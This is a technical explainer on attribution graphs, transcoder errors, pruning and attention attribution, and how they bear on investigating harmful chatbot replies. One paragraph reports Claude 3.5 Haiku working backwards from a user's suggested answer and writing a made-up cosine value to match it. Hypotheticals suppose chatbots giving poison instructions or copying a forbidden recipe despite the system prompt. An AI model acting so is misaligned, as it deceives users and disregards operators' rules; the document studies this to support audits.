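Research on sparse autoencoders suggests that errors have a good deal of structure, which makes them harder to ignore than random noise would be. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether a linear function of an activation could predict the error, which is the difference between the activation and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. They used activations from two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested the predictions on text that they had not used to fit the function.

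A linear function could predict the autoencoders' error to a surprising extent. Across the autoencoders tested, it accounted for 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the error's squared length, and 15 to 72 per cent of the variation in the error vector itself, which includes its direction. Random noise would have given figures close to zero.

Engels and colleagues then separated the predictable part, which they call linear error, from the nonlinear part. They suggest that the linear part contains concepts the autoencoder has not yet learned, and that larger autoencoders would learn some of them. But in the middle layers they examined, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew, provided that the number of active features was fixed.

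To see whether the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differed in content, the researchers trained a new autoencoder on each. The one for nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for linear error, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, so it remains uncertain whether nonlinear error is different in kind or just harder to learn. It still affects the network's predictions, since adding either part back to the reconstruction improved next-token predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size.

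They also found that large and small autoencoders mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly. If transcoders behave similarly, a developer who trained a larger one after an incident could expect smaller errors on such a word, but it would probably still be among the worst reconstructed.

An analyst may be able to give error nodes some inputs. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, reconstructions of the immediately preceding parts of the network predicted 6 to 10 per cent of the total error. This could let them trace a little of the error back, but at least 90 per cent would still have no known source.

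These percentages may not hold for transcoders. A transcoder predicts the output of a nonlinear layer, so a linear function of the transcoder's input may predict less of its error.

Researchers have also disagreed about how disruptive the errors are. Engels and colleagues cite work by Gurnee, who found that replacing activations with reconstructions harmed next-token prediction more than random changes of the same length did. Two later studies (Heimersheim and Mendel; Lee and Heimersheim) instead compared the errors with changes in the direction from one real activation to another, and found no gap. On that evidence, an error is about as disruptive as moving the network's state towards its state on unrelated text, which could easily change a reply.

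Some later work treats the errors as a warning sign. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a classifier to detect faulty steps in a model's written reasoning. Its inputs include the total and average influence of the graph's error nodes, the number of features, the confidence of the prediction and other measurements. Singhal and Kumar used reconstruction error in a similar way to look for changes made by fine-tuning. An investigator can use the size and location of errors in this way without knowing what the errors contain.

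### Measuring influence

The number of error nodes is a poor measure of their importance. A large error may have no effect on the token under investigation, while a small one may affect it through dozens of features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure a node's influence on that token's logit by adding up the strengths of all paths from the node to the logit.

The calculation starts with a matrix A, which has one row for each target in the graph and one column for each source. Each entry is the absolute value of the edge weight from source to target, divided by the sum of the absolute values in that row. If row t has 0.3 in column s, then s supplies 30 per cent of the input to t, ignoring sign.

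The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix A² contains the summed strength of all two-step paths, A³ does the same for three steps, and so on. Total influence is the sum:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

There is a shortcut for calculating it. Multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels every term except the identity matrix I. So I + B is the inverse of I − A, which gives

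B = (I − A)^-1 − I

The sum has a finite number of terms because edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, so no path can loop back.

A node's influence on the logit is also the probability that a random walk backwards through the graph reaches that node. The walk starts at the logit and moves to one of its inputs, chosen with a probability equal to that input's share. It repeats this step from each new node and stops at a prompt token or an error node, because neither has any inputs.

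### The replacement score and the completeness score

The replacement score is the total influence of the prompt's tokens on the logit, which equals the probability that the walk ends at a token rather than an error node. Nothing leads into an error node, so a path from a token to the logit can't contain one. The score therefore measures the share of influence that an analyst can trace back to the prompt.

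The completeness score gives partial credit. For each node v that has inputs, let g(v) be the share of its input that comes from nodes other than error nodes. Zhuo and colleagues, who give exact definitions of both scores, write completeness as an average of these shares:

Completeness = Σ_v B(logit, v) g(v) / Σ_v B(logit, v)

Each node is weighted by its influence on the logit, and the logit has a weight of one. In the walk, completeness is the share of all steps that do not land on an error node.

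A graph with one feature is enough to show how the scores work. Feature f receives +4 from a token e and +1 from an error node r1. The logit receives +3 from f, −1 directly from e, and +1 from a second error node, r2.

| Target | Source | Edge | Share of the target's input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature f | token e | +4 | 0.8 |
| Feature f | error r1 | +1 | 0.2 |
| Logit | feature f | +3 | 0.6 |
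| Logit | token e | −1 | 0.2 |
| Logit | error r2 | +1 | 0.2 |

The token has an influence of 0.2 through its direct edge and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 through f, so the replacement score is 0.68. The error nodes supply the other 0.32, with 0.12 from r1 and 0.2 from r2. Both f and the logit get 0.8 of their input from non-error nodes, so the completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.8) / 1.6 = 0.80.

### Why neither score is a percentage of the output

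Removing both errors leaves 47 per cent of the logit, so the scores of 80 and 68 per cent are not the share of the logit that the graph explains. Without the errors, the input to f falls from 5 to 4, and its contribution to the logit falls in proportion, from 3 to 2.4. The token still contributes −1 directly, so the logit is 1.4 instead of 3.

The scores are higher because they ignore signs. The token raises the logit by 2.4 through f and lowers it by 1 directly, so its effects partly cancel. The replacement score adds them together as if both had raised the logit. Changing the signs of the two direct edges to the logit gives very different results without changing either score:

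| Edge from e to logit | Edge from r2 to logit | Logit with errors | Logit without errors | Share remaining | Completeness | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | 5 | 3.4 | 68% | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| −1 | +1 | 3 | 1.4 | 47% | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| +1 | −1 | 3 | 3.4 | 113% | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.4 | 140% | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The first row, where every edge is positive, is the only one in which the replacement score equals the share of the logit that remains. Real graphs also contain negative edges. For example, when the 18-layer model names Michael Jordan's sport, basketball features raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the logit for "football".

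In the last two rows, r2 lowers the logit. If the logit is for a harmful token, r2 might carry some tendency to refuse that the transcoder failed to capture. In the first two rows, it might instead carry part of the reason for complying. The scores are identical even though these are opposite findings about the model's safety, so an investigator has to look at the signed edges to see whether the errors raise or lower the logit.

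Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero instead of taking their absolute values. In the original example, this would change the replacement score to 0.60 and the completeness score to 0.77, both still well above 47 per cent.

A decisive error can also look negligible when a feature's other inputs nearly cancel. Suppose a feature receives +50 and −49 from other features and +1 from an error node. The error's share is 1 per cent after normalisation, but it supplies half of the feature's net input of 2. If the feature has a threshold of 1.5, it is active only because of the error.

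Thresholds matter in the one-feature graph as well. If f had a threshold of 4.5, removing r1 would switch it off, and the logit without errors would be −1 instead of 1.4. The scores wouldn't change, because their formula doesn't include thresholds.

Even the 47 per cent is not a meaningful share of the output, because adding 10 to every logit would change it from 1.4 out of 3 to 11.4 out of 13, or 88 per cent, without changing the probabilities. Probabilities are a better basis for comparison. If the only other possible token had a logit of 2, and removing the errors left that logit unchanged, the target's probability would fall from 73 to 35 per cent, making the other token more likely.

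Both scores also count every feature as explained, whether or not anyone understands it. Ameisen and colleagues describe the gap between their descriptions of features and what the features represent as another major source of error. Their descriptions are usually much too coarse to predict exactly when a feature will be active. An analyst might label a feature "dangerous request" when it responds only to certain requests about weapons, and this mistake would not lower either score.

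### Longer paths raise completeness

The two scores are closely related. A walk can land on at most one error node, because it stops there, and the probability that it does so is one minus the replacement score. If the walk takes N steps on average, then

Completeness = 1 − (1 − Replacement) / N

In the worked example, every walk takes one step from the logit, and 60 per cent of walks take a second step from f. N is therefore 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, and the formula gives 1 − 0.32/1.6 = 0.80, as before.

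Completeness can therefore rise without the explanation improving. If the graph had a second feature between f and the logit that only copied f, with no error of its own, N would rise to 2.2 and completeness to 0.85. The replacement score would still be 0.68, and removing the errors would still reduce the logit to 47 per cent of its value.

A graph with no features can still score above zero. If the transcoder in the example had captured nothing, the +3 from f would come from error nodes instead. The logit would receive −1 from the token and +4 from error nodes, and both scores would be 0.20.

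### Published scores

Ameisen and colleagues give scores for a prompt about interviews with patent examiners. The 18-layer model completes the prompt with "telephone". Draye and colleagues published approximate results for their cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) in March 2026, and Zhuo and colleagues compared four CLT designs in November 2026.

| Source | Network | Transcoder | Prompts | Completeness | Replacement |
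| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model | CLT, 10 million features | one ("telephone") | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model | per-layer, 10 million features | one ("telephone") | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | CLTs | not stated | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT, JumpReLU | 100, filtered | 0.897 | 0.589 |
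| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT, top 10 in each layer | same 100 | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT, budget shared across a batch | same 100 | 0.889 | 0.578 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT, top 360 across all layers | same 100 | 0.902 | 0.617 |

On the telephone prompt, the two kinds of transcoder have almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores. The formula implies that this is because their walks differ in length, taking about 2.0 steps in the CLT's graph and 2.9 in the per-layer graph. The risk of landing on an error node is similar at each step, so a longer walk is more likely to reach one.

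Path length also helps to explain a difference between studies. The best design in the Qwen tests has a replacement score of 0.617, almost the same as the CLT's on the telephone prompt, but its completeness is 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the CLT. Walks through its graphs average about four steps. The share of influence that can be traced back to the prompt is nearly identical in both cases, although a reader who compared only completeness would conclude that the Qwen graphs had half as much unexplained influence.

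The choice of prompts makes the studies hard to compare even on the replacement score. The telephone prompt is one of the simple ones that Ameisen and colleagues used while developing their method. Draye and colleagues do not say which prompts their averages cover. They do show one graph, for GPT-2 on a prompt asking for the opposite of "large", with a replacement score of 0.77. Zhuo and colleagues sampled text and excluded easy predictions. They kept a prompt only if the model's top choice was the real next token, its probability was below about 82 per cent, and the token was rare and had not appeared in the prompt. Harmful replies often repeat words from the user's request, and this filter excludes predictions of repeated tokens.

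The studies also differ in which outputs they trace. Zhuo and colleagues score the graph for the single most likely token. When a graph has several target tokens, Ameisen and colleagues weight each by its probability. If the harmful token had a probability of 1 per cent and the other targets had 94 per cent between them, the harmful token would determine only about a hundredth of the score, which could stay high even if errors dominated the paths to that token. An investigator should therefore calculate the scores with the harmful token as the only target.

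Using more active features per token can also raise a transcoder's replacement score. In the Qwen tests, the JumpReLU design had the largest reconstruction error but the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to its 452 active features per token, compared with 360 or fewer for the others, because more active features give influence more paths that avoid error nodes.

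Software settings also affect the scores, especially for long conversations. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces inputs for only the 7,500 most influential features in each graph, and *circuit-tracer* has the same limit by default. At 360 active features per token, a 500-token conversation has 180,000 active features. When Ameisen and colleagues build a graph gradually for a long prompt, their influence estimates count features not yet traced as errors. Pruned nodes also count as errors, so pruning lowers a graph's scores. Ameisen and colleagues show pruned telephone graphs, but it is unclear whether the scores printed with them were calculated before or after pruning.

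Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems. Zhuo and colleagues used the same network and the same 100 prompts for all four designs, so the increase in replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 probably comes from the better allocation of features. But they report only averages, and the score for a single harmful reply could be far above or below them.

The scores also don't test whether the graph's edges are accurate, and the edges may be less accurate in long conversations. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, built graphs for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in which each node represents a feature's activity over a whole turn. They tested the strongest edges on 300 conversations, 100 each of two, four and six turns, by changing the source feature and measuring the effect on the target. The edges matched the measured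 effects less closely in longer conversations. A high score for a harmful reply at the end of a long chat therefore doesn't guarantee that the graph's edges are accurate.

A developer could interpret the score of a single harmful reply by also scoring harmless conversations of similar length, using the same network, transcoder and settings. A replacement score of 0.5 for the harmful reply would be ordinary if the harmless conversations also scored about 0.5. If they scored about 0.7, the developer would have reason to look for the layers and words where the extra error enters, and to check whether it raises or lowers the harmful token's logit.

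## Pruning the graph and the share it discards

A full attribution graph is too large to read, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune a graph before they interpret it, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the traced token. The pruned graph of a harmful reply leaves out some features that the transcoder captured correctly, as well as everything it missed.

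### How the algorithm chooses

The algorithm first removes nodes and then removes edges. It ranks the nodes by their influence on the logit, which is the summed strength of all paths from the node to the logit. Starting from the top, it keeps nodes until they hold 80 per cent of the total influence of all nodes. It then gives each remaining edge a score:

score(s→t) = A(t, s) × influence(t)

Here A(t, s) is the share of t's input that comes from s. The algorithm recalculates these shares after removing nodes, so the shares of the remaining inputs add up to one. For a logit, influence(t) is the token's probability. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98 per cent of the total score.

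With these settings, pruning typically keeps about one node in ten and one edge in 500, depending on the length of the prompt. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret. The *circuit-tracer* library has the same defaults, according to its PyPI page, but users can change them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, who introduced the library in *circuit-tracer* (2025), use an edge threshold of 0.95 in their example. Two analysts can therefore publish different graphs of the same output simply because they chose different thresholds.

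The total influence used for pruning counts a path once for every node on it, so a path with five features adds to the influence of all five. A node threshold of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the graph explains 80 per cent of the logit.

Pruning can also remove nodes that matter to the harmful token when a graph traces several possible next tokens at once, because the algorithm, like the scores, weights each token by its probability. If half the influence on a harmful token with a probability of 1 per cent passes through one feature, that feature's weighted influence may be only 0.005, and the algorithm may drop it. Tracing only the harmful token avoids this too.

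In a long conversation, much of the selection happens before pruning starts. The library's default limit of 7,500 features would exclude 96 per cent of those active in the 500-token conversation described earlier, and the 0.8 threshold would apply only to the remaining 4 per cent.

### Pruning the worked example

The one-feature graph from the discussion of error nodes is small enough to prune by hand. It has a token e, a feature f and two error nodes, r1 and r2. Their influences on the logit add up to 1.6.

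| Node | Influence on the logit | Share of the total | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token e | 0.68 | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Feature f | 0.60 | 37.5% | 80% |
| Error r2 | 0.20 | 12.5% | 92.5% |
| Error r1 | 0.12 | 7.5% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.8, pruning keeps the token (e) and the feature (f) and removes both error nodes. The remaining edges run from e to f, from f to the logit and from e to the logit. With the recalculated shares, their scores are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, and the algorithm needs all three to reach 98 per cent. Without the two errors, the logit would be less than half its actual value, but the pruned graph looks like a full explanation because it traces every input back to the prompt.

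The completeness and replacement scores reflect the missing errors only if the analyst accounts for the pruned nodes. Ameisen and colleagues do this by counting them as errors. In the example, pruning removed only error nodes, so completeness stays at 0.80 and the replacement score at 0.68. Scoring the pruned graph as if it were the whole graph would raise both to 1.0.

Pruning could also remove every error node from a real graph. The error nodes' share of the total influence is always one minus the completeness score, so in the example their share is 20 per cent. If the full graph has a completeness of at least 0.80, as most published ones do, the error nodes together hold no more than the fifth of total influence that pruning discards. Pruning would remove them all if each had less influence than every feature and token that stayed. This is more likely in a long conversation, where thousands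 of error nodes may share the unexplained influence. An investigator who sees few error nodes in a pruned graph therefore can't conclude that the transcoder worked well on that reply.

The published pseudocode does not exempt error nodes from pruning. Hanna and colleagues write that *circuit-tracer* uses the same algorithm and includes error nodes in its matrix of edges. By that description, the library should also drop any error node that ranks too low.

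Anyone who copies the pseudocode will need to correct it. It multiplies the influence matrix by the logit weights without transposing the matrix, which would give every node an influence of zero. It also has no rule for keeping the logit, which has no influence on itself and would rank last. It drops the node that takes the running total past the threshold, whereas the library's documentation describes the threshold as a minimum to reach. In the example, the two rules give the same result at 0.8, but at 0.9 only the library's rule would keep r2. Even in a graph with hundreds of nodes, the results differ by at most one node.

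### The cost on a real prompt

Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph at four thresholds. Given the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "SG".

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Each successive cut lowers completeness more per node removed. Going from 236 nodes to 137 lowers it by 0.04, or about 0.0004 per node. Going from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12, or about 0.004 per node, ten times as much. At the default threshold, 30 per cent of the input to the graph's nodes, weighted by influence, comes from errors or from nodes that the reader can't see. At a threshold of 0.95, 13 per cent does.

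The replacement score would probably be lower, since it gives no partial credit. Ameisen and colleagues don't report it for these four graphs. If paths back from the logit took an average of two steps to reach a token, an error or a missing node, a completeness of 0.70 would mean a replacement score of 0.40.

The acronym example is a single prompt with a simple task. More generally, Ameisen and colleagues report that they can cut the number of nodes tenfold while losing only 20 per cent of completeness. That loss may be acceptable to a researcher looking for the main mechanism. It is harder to accept in an inquiry into why a model did not refuse, because a weak refusal signal could fall below the pruning threshold.

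### Supernodes and hand-drawn diagrams

Analysts usually reduce the graph again by hand. They pick the nodes that seem important and combine similar ones into supernodes, the boxes in a published diagram. Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on the point they want to make about the mechanism. They prefer to group features that promote each other and push later nodes in the same direction. They tried automatic clustering, using the features' decoder vectors or the edges of the graph, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed.

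To draw an edge from supernode S to supernode T, they take a weighted average over the features in T:

edge(S→T) = Σ_t x(t) A(t, S) / Σ_t x(t)

A(t, S) is the sum of the edges into feature t from all the members of S. The weight x(t) is the fraction of t's input that comes from outside T. Suppose T has two features. The first gets all its input from outside T, including 60 per cent from S. The second gets 80 per cent from the first and 20 per cent from outside T, half of which comes from S. The edge from S to T is (1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 1.2, or about 0.52, compared with 0.35 for a simple average. The formula sensibly gives more weight to the feature that brings information into the group, but the diagram no longer shows that the two features have very different inputs.

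The labels on the boxes hide other differences. The supernode for Michael Jordan in one diagram includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Boxes with the same label may also contain different features in different graphs. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Likewise, the diagrams for two harmful replies might both have a box labelled "refusal" even though the boxes share no features, so an investigator should compare the features before concluding that the same mechanism failed twice.

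Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the output their diagrams account for. The diagrams often leave out parts that are "boring" but necessary, such as features that mark an addition prompt as a maths problem. Leaving them out makes sense when the question is how the model adds two numbers, but it is less clear what counts as boring in a harmful reply. A feature for "the assistant is answering a question" might be active in nearly every conversation and still help to explain why the model answered a harmful request instead of refusing it.

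### Automatic grouping by probe prompts

An experienced analyst can take about two hours to work through one graph by hand, according to a report cited by Birardi and Paulo (2026) in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They automated the grouping of features with a method that infers what a feature does from how it responds to several related prompts. They tested it on Gemma-2-2B with a public cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of about 2.5 million features.

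For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model lists the main concepts, such as Dallas, Texas and capital, and writes a few short probe prompts about them, including "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". The method records where each feature is most active in each probe. Fixed rules then assign the feature one of four roles: detecting a particular word, detecting a family of related words, responding to a relationship, or promoting an upcoming word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

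One feature in layer 20 shows why a single prompt is not enough to label a feature. On the original prompt, it is most active on "is" and looks like a detector for that word. Across the probes, it is also active on "the" and "as", and it peaks just before the word "capital", so its label under the rules is "Say (capital)".

The graph for the Dallas prompt had 1,182 features after an initial pruning by influence. The method placed 458 of them in eight supernodes. Birardi and Paulo compared the result with a human-annotated graph of the same prompt on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs.

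| How the graph was reduced | Features kept | Supernodes | Completeness | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By hand | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Probe prompts | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

The hand-made graph has a completeness of 0.70, but its replacement score means that 70 per cent of the influence on the output can't be traced to the prompt through the features shown. The automatic graph does much better with only three more boxes, because each box holds an average of 57 features instead of about four. A simple diagram can therefore keep more of the graph, but the reader then has to trust the labels on much larger groups of features.

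The scores don't test those labels, because they depend only on which features are in the graph. Dividing the same 458 features into eight random groups would give the same 0.83 and 0.53. Birardi and Paulo tested the groups separately, by changing the features' activity to redirect the model from one state capital to another. Changing the automatic groups worked for 40 of 49 states, compared with 38 for the groups in the hand-made graph. The 21 hand-picked features were nearly as good for steering the model, though they accounted for far less of the influence.

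Harmful replies would be a harder test than Birardi and Paulo's prompts, which are short factual questions whose main concepts are obvious. The probes cover only concepts that the language model generated. If a chatbot gave out instructions for a poison because the user had claimed to be a nurse, someone would have to suspect that the claim mattered before writing a probe for it. Otherwise, the features for the claim might fall outside the labelled groups, and a reader could mistake them for clutter.

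### Is the discarded part noise?

Pruning would do little harm if the discarded nodes had no real effect on the output. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question by measuring how well a small part of a network can reproduce the output of the whole. They used ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and thousands of short Wikipedia passages.

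They worked with the original networks, without transcoders. Each edge in their graphs is something added to the residual stream: the output of an MLP layer, what one attention head copies from one token to another, or the stream itself carried forward. A 100-token prompt gives about 5 million edges in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer. Starting from the final prediction, they repeatedly added the available edge with the largest share of its target's input, judged by the size of the edge's vector. They then set all other edges to zero, ran the model and compared its probabilities with the original ones.

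About 0.1 per cent of the edges were enough to recover the most likely token. With 1 per cent, the reduced network could reproduce the most likely tokens that make up 40 to 60 per cent of the total probability. The probabilities still didn't fully match, so some of the other 99 per cent of edges must also have mattered. Going further took around ten times as many edges, each adding little. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the rest of the distribution comes from many fairly independent paths whose small effects add up.

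This matters when pruning the graph of an unlikely output, because a harmful token with a probability of 1 per cent could lie well outside the part of the distribution that a small subgraph reproduces. Rare words also tended to need more of the network than common ones, with correlations of −0.22 to −0.45 between word frequency and the amount of computation across models. Uncertain predictions needed somewhat more too, but the link was weaker (an average correlation of 0.22). A harmful token could be both rare and uncertain, for example if it names an unusual chemical at a point where the model might have refused.

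The percentages don't carry over directly to attribution graphs. Transcoders are meant to gather scattered activity into a few features, so they might leave less influence in the tail. The size of an edge's vector is also only a rough guide to its importance, so a better way of choosing edges might reproduce more of the output with fewer edges. Setting edges to zero can also disturb the network, although a gentler way of removing attention edges gave consistent results.

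The acronym graph has a long tail, however. If its thresholds describe the shares of influence kept, the top 27 nodes hold about 70 per cent, an average of 2.6 per cent each. The 99 nodes that disappear between 0.95 and 0.9 hold about 5 per cent, or 0.05 per cent each. Together, those 99 have about as much influence as two average nodes from the top 27.

Whether a long tail of discarded edges changes the explanation depends on their signs. Suppose the edges that survive pruning add 8 to a harmful token's logit, and 200 discarded edges each have a size of 0.01. If half the discarded edges are positive and half negative, they cancel and the logit is 8. If all are negative, the logit is 6, and the pruned graph omits many small effects that together made the harmful token less likely. The discarded edges hold 20 per cent of the input by absolute size in both cases, so the scores are the same.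 An investigator can tell the cases apart by subtracting the surviving edges from the node's total input. Because the edges into a node add up to that total, the difference is the net effect of everything removed.

### What to report with a pruned graph

Anyone presenting a pruned graph as an explanation of a harmful output should give the node and edge thresholds, any limit on the number of features, and the tokens traced. They should also report both scores for the full graph, the pruned graph and the final diagram, counting everything left out as error. Without the full graph's scores, a reader can't tell whether a low score comes from a poor transcoder or heavy pruning.

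The analyst should also repeat the pruning at other thresholds, because the conclusion may change. In the worked example, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 under the pseudocode's rule removes the feature and leaves only the token, with its direct edge of −1 to the logit. The token then appears to make the output less likely. In the full graph, the token also adds 2.4 through the feature, so its overall effect is +1.4.

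Real graphs have many more nodes and should rarely change so abruptly, but a similar reversal could affect the analysis of a harmful reply. If features for refusal appear at a threshold of 0.95 but not at the default of 0.8, an analyst who used only the default might report that the model never detected the danger, when it had detected it too weakly to refuse.

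## What fixed attention and inactive features leave out

An unpruned graph built with a perfect transcoder would have a completeness score of 1 but still leave out two kinds of cause. It would show what information the attention heads moved between tokens, but not why they attended to those tokens. And because it contains only active features, it couldn't show why a refusal feature stayed off. Neither omission would appear as an error node, because error nodes represent only what the transcoder fails to reconstruct.

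### Attention as a given

An edge that runs through an attention head is proportional to the head's attention weight, so cutting the weight from 0.3 to 0.03 in the earlier example would cut the edge from 3 to 0.3. The weight can determine whether a feature matters at all, but the graph doesn't show what produced the weight. The completeness score still counts the whole edge as explained because the edge starts at a feature.

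Fixing the attention patterns did little harm in the case studies that Ameisen and colleagues chose, but they found many prompts where it made the graphs "essentially useless".

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I ..." with "Sally". In the graph, edges run from features on the earlier "Sally" straight to features that promote the word, and to its logit. This shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because the name was already in the prompt. Research on very small transformers suggests a fuller explanation. These models have induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. At the second "Aunt", such a head attends to the "Sally" that followed the first "Aunt" and copies it. The graph omits this matching because it happens in the QK circuit.

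In another example, a user asks what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B. The graph traces this to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" and to the letter B itself, without showing how Haiku picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues then found three "correct answer" features that were active on the right option, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. They seem to work by drawing attention to option B, which is why the graph misses their role.

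*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a case closer to a safety investigation. Haiku was given a problem involving cos(23423), which it can't calculate, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The graph shows that Haiku worked backwards from that answer. It was about to multiply the cosine by 5, so it wrote 0.8 as the cosine's value. But the graph doesn't show why Haiku attended to the user's answer. The researchers suggest that features for sycophancy or for using hints might be involved, but they have no evidence for this from the graph.

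The graph of a harmful reply could have the same gap. Suppose a chatbot copies a dangerous recipe from a document the user pasted in, although the system prompt forbids it. The graph would trace the recipe back to the document, but it wouldn't show why the model attended to that passage and not to the system prompt.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

An attention score depends on two positions: the query position, for which the head is gathering information, and the key position, from which it might read. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split the score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. For a single head, the score is

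score = x_qᵀ W x_k / √d

Here x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the query and key positions, W combines the head's query and key matrices, and d is the length of the head's query vectors. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to write each stream as a sum of features, a constant bias and a reconstruction error. Multiplying out the product gives a separate term for each pair of components. For feature i at the query position and feature j at the key position, the term is

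a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W v_j) / √d

where a is a feature's activation and v is its decoder vector. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the other terms, leaving aside the errors: each feature also interacts with the bias at the other position, and the two biases interact with each other. All the terms add up to the score, so an analyst can list them by size and read off the pairs that contributed most.

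The multiple-choice prompt shows how this works. Kamath and colleagues found heads that tend to attend to "correct answer" features at all times, because those features interact with the query-side bias. The tendency is stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. To take made-up numbers, suppose every option has a basic score of 1. The bias adds 1 to an option with an active "correct answer" feature, and a "multiple choice" feature at the query position adds another 2. If we ignore all other tokens, the softmax gives these attention weights:

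| Situation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Attention on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Correct answer" active on B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 91% |
| Same, without the "multiple choice" feature | 1 | 2 | 1 | 58% |
| "Correct answer" active on both A and B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 49% |

In the last row, B has the same score as in the first row, made up of the same pairs, but receives only about half as much attention because A now competes with it. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They can calculate the pairs for every position, but they have to search by hand for the competing positions that mattered.

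Explaining a head's attention is useful only if that head contributed to the output. Similar breakdowns of attention scores had appeared in 2024, in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024). Kamath and colleagues added a systematic way to find the heads behind each edge. They call a head's contribution to an edge its head loading:

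loading(h) = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention_h(p_s, p_t)

The source feature s is at position p_s and the target t is at position p_t. O_h and V_h are the output and value matrices of head h, and the last factor is that head's attention weight between the two positions.

This formula works only if the edge doesn't pass through a chain of heads, which in a transcoder graph it often could. In a network with 32 heads per layer, a signal can go through any one of them or skip them all, so it has 33 options at each layer. Across ten layers, that makes 33¹⁰, or about 1.5 quadrillion, possible routes, before counting the positions along the way. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by placing a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. Edges then run only between adjacent layers, so several heads can share an edge but can't form a chain.

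### What the pairs revealed

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method recovered both halves of induction. At the first "Sally", "first name" features interact with features for a title before a name, so the heads attend to "Aunt" and copy over the information that it was the previous token. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the key side of these heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names.

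The most useful example for an investigator is a pair of prompts about a banana. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether it is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In the "yellow" graph, a feature for plausible properties leads to "Yes", and in the "red" graph, a feature for discordant statements leads to "No". Both features get strong inputs from the word "banana", and those inputs don't differ in a way that explains the opposite answers. The difference is in the attention heads, where one group attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Changing the colour features that these heads take as input was enough to turn "Yes" into "No".

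An analyst with only the ordinary graphs might have concluded that Haiku recalled the colour of bananas and compared it with the colour in the question. Kamath and colleagues expected this too but found no clear evidence of it. The attention heads seem to check directly whether the colour in the question matches bananas. A model might use similar heads to judge whether a user's story fits their request. If so, an ordinary graph of a harmful reply would omit that check.

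### What attention attribution costs

If 100 features are active at each position, there are 10,000 feature pairs to examine per attention head for every two positions. The computation may also be spread over many heads. To change the "Sally" prediction, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the rest, so they suspect that later heads compensate when one head stops attending.

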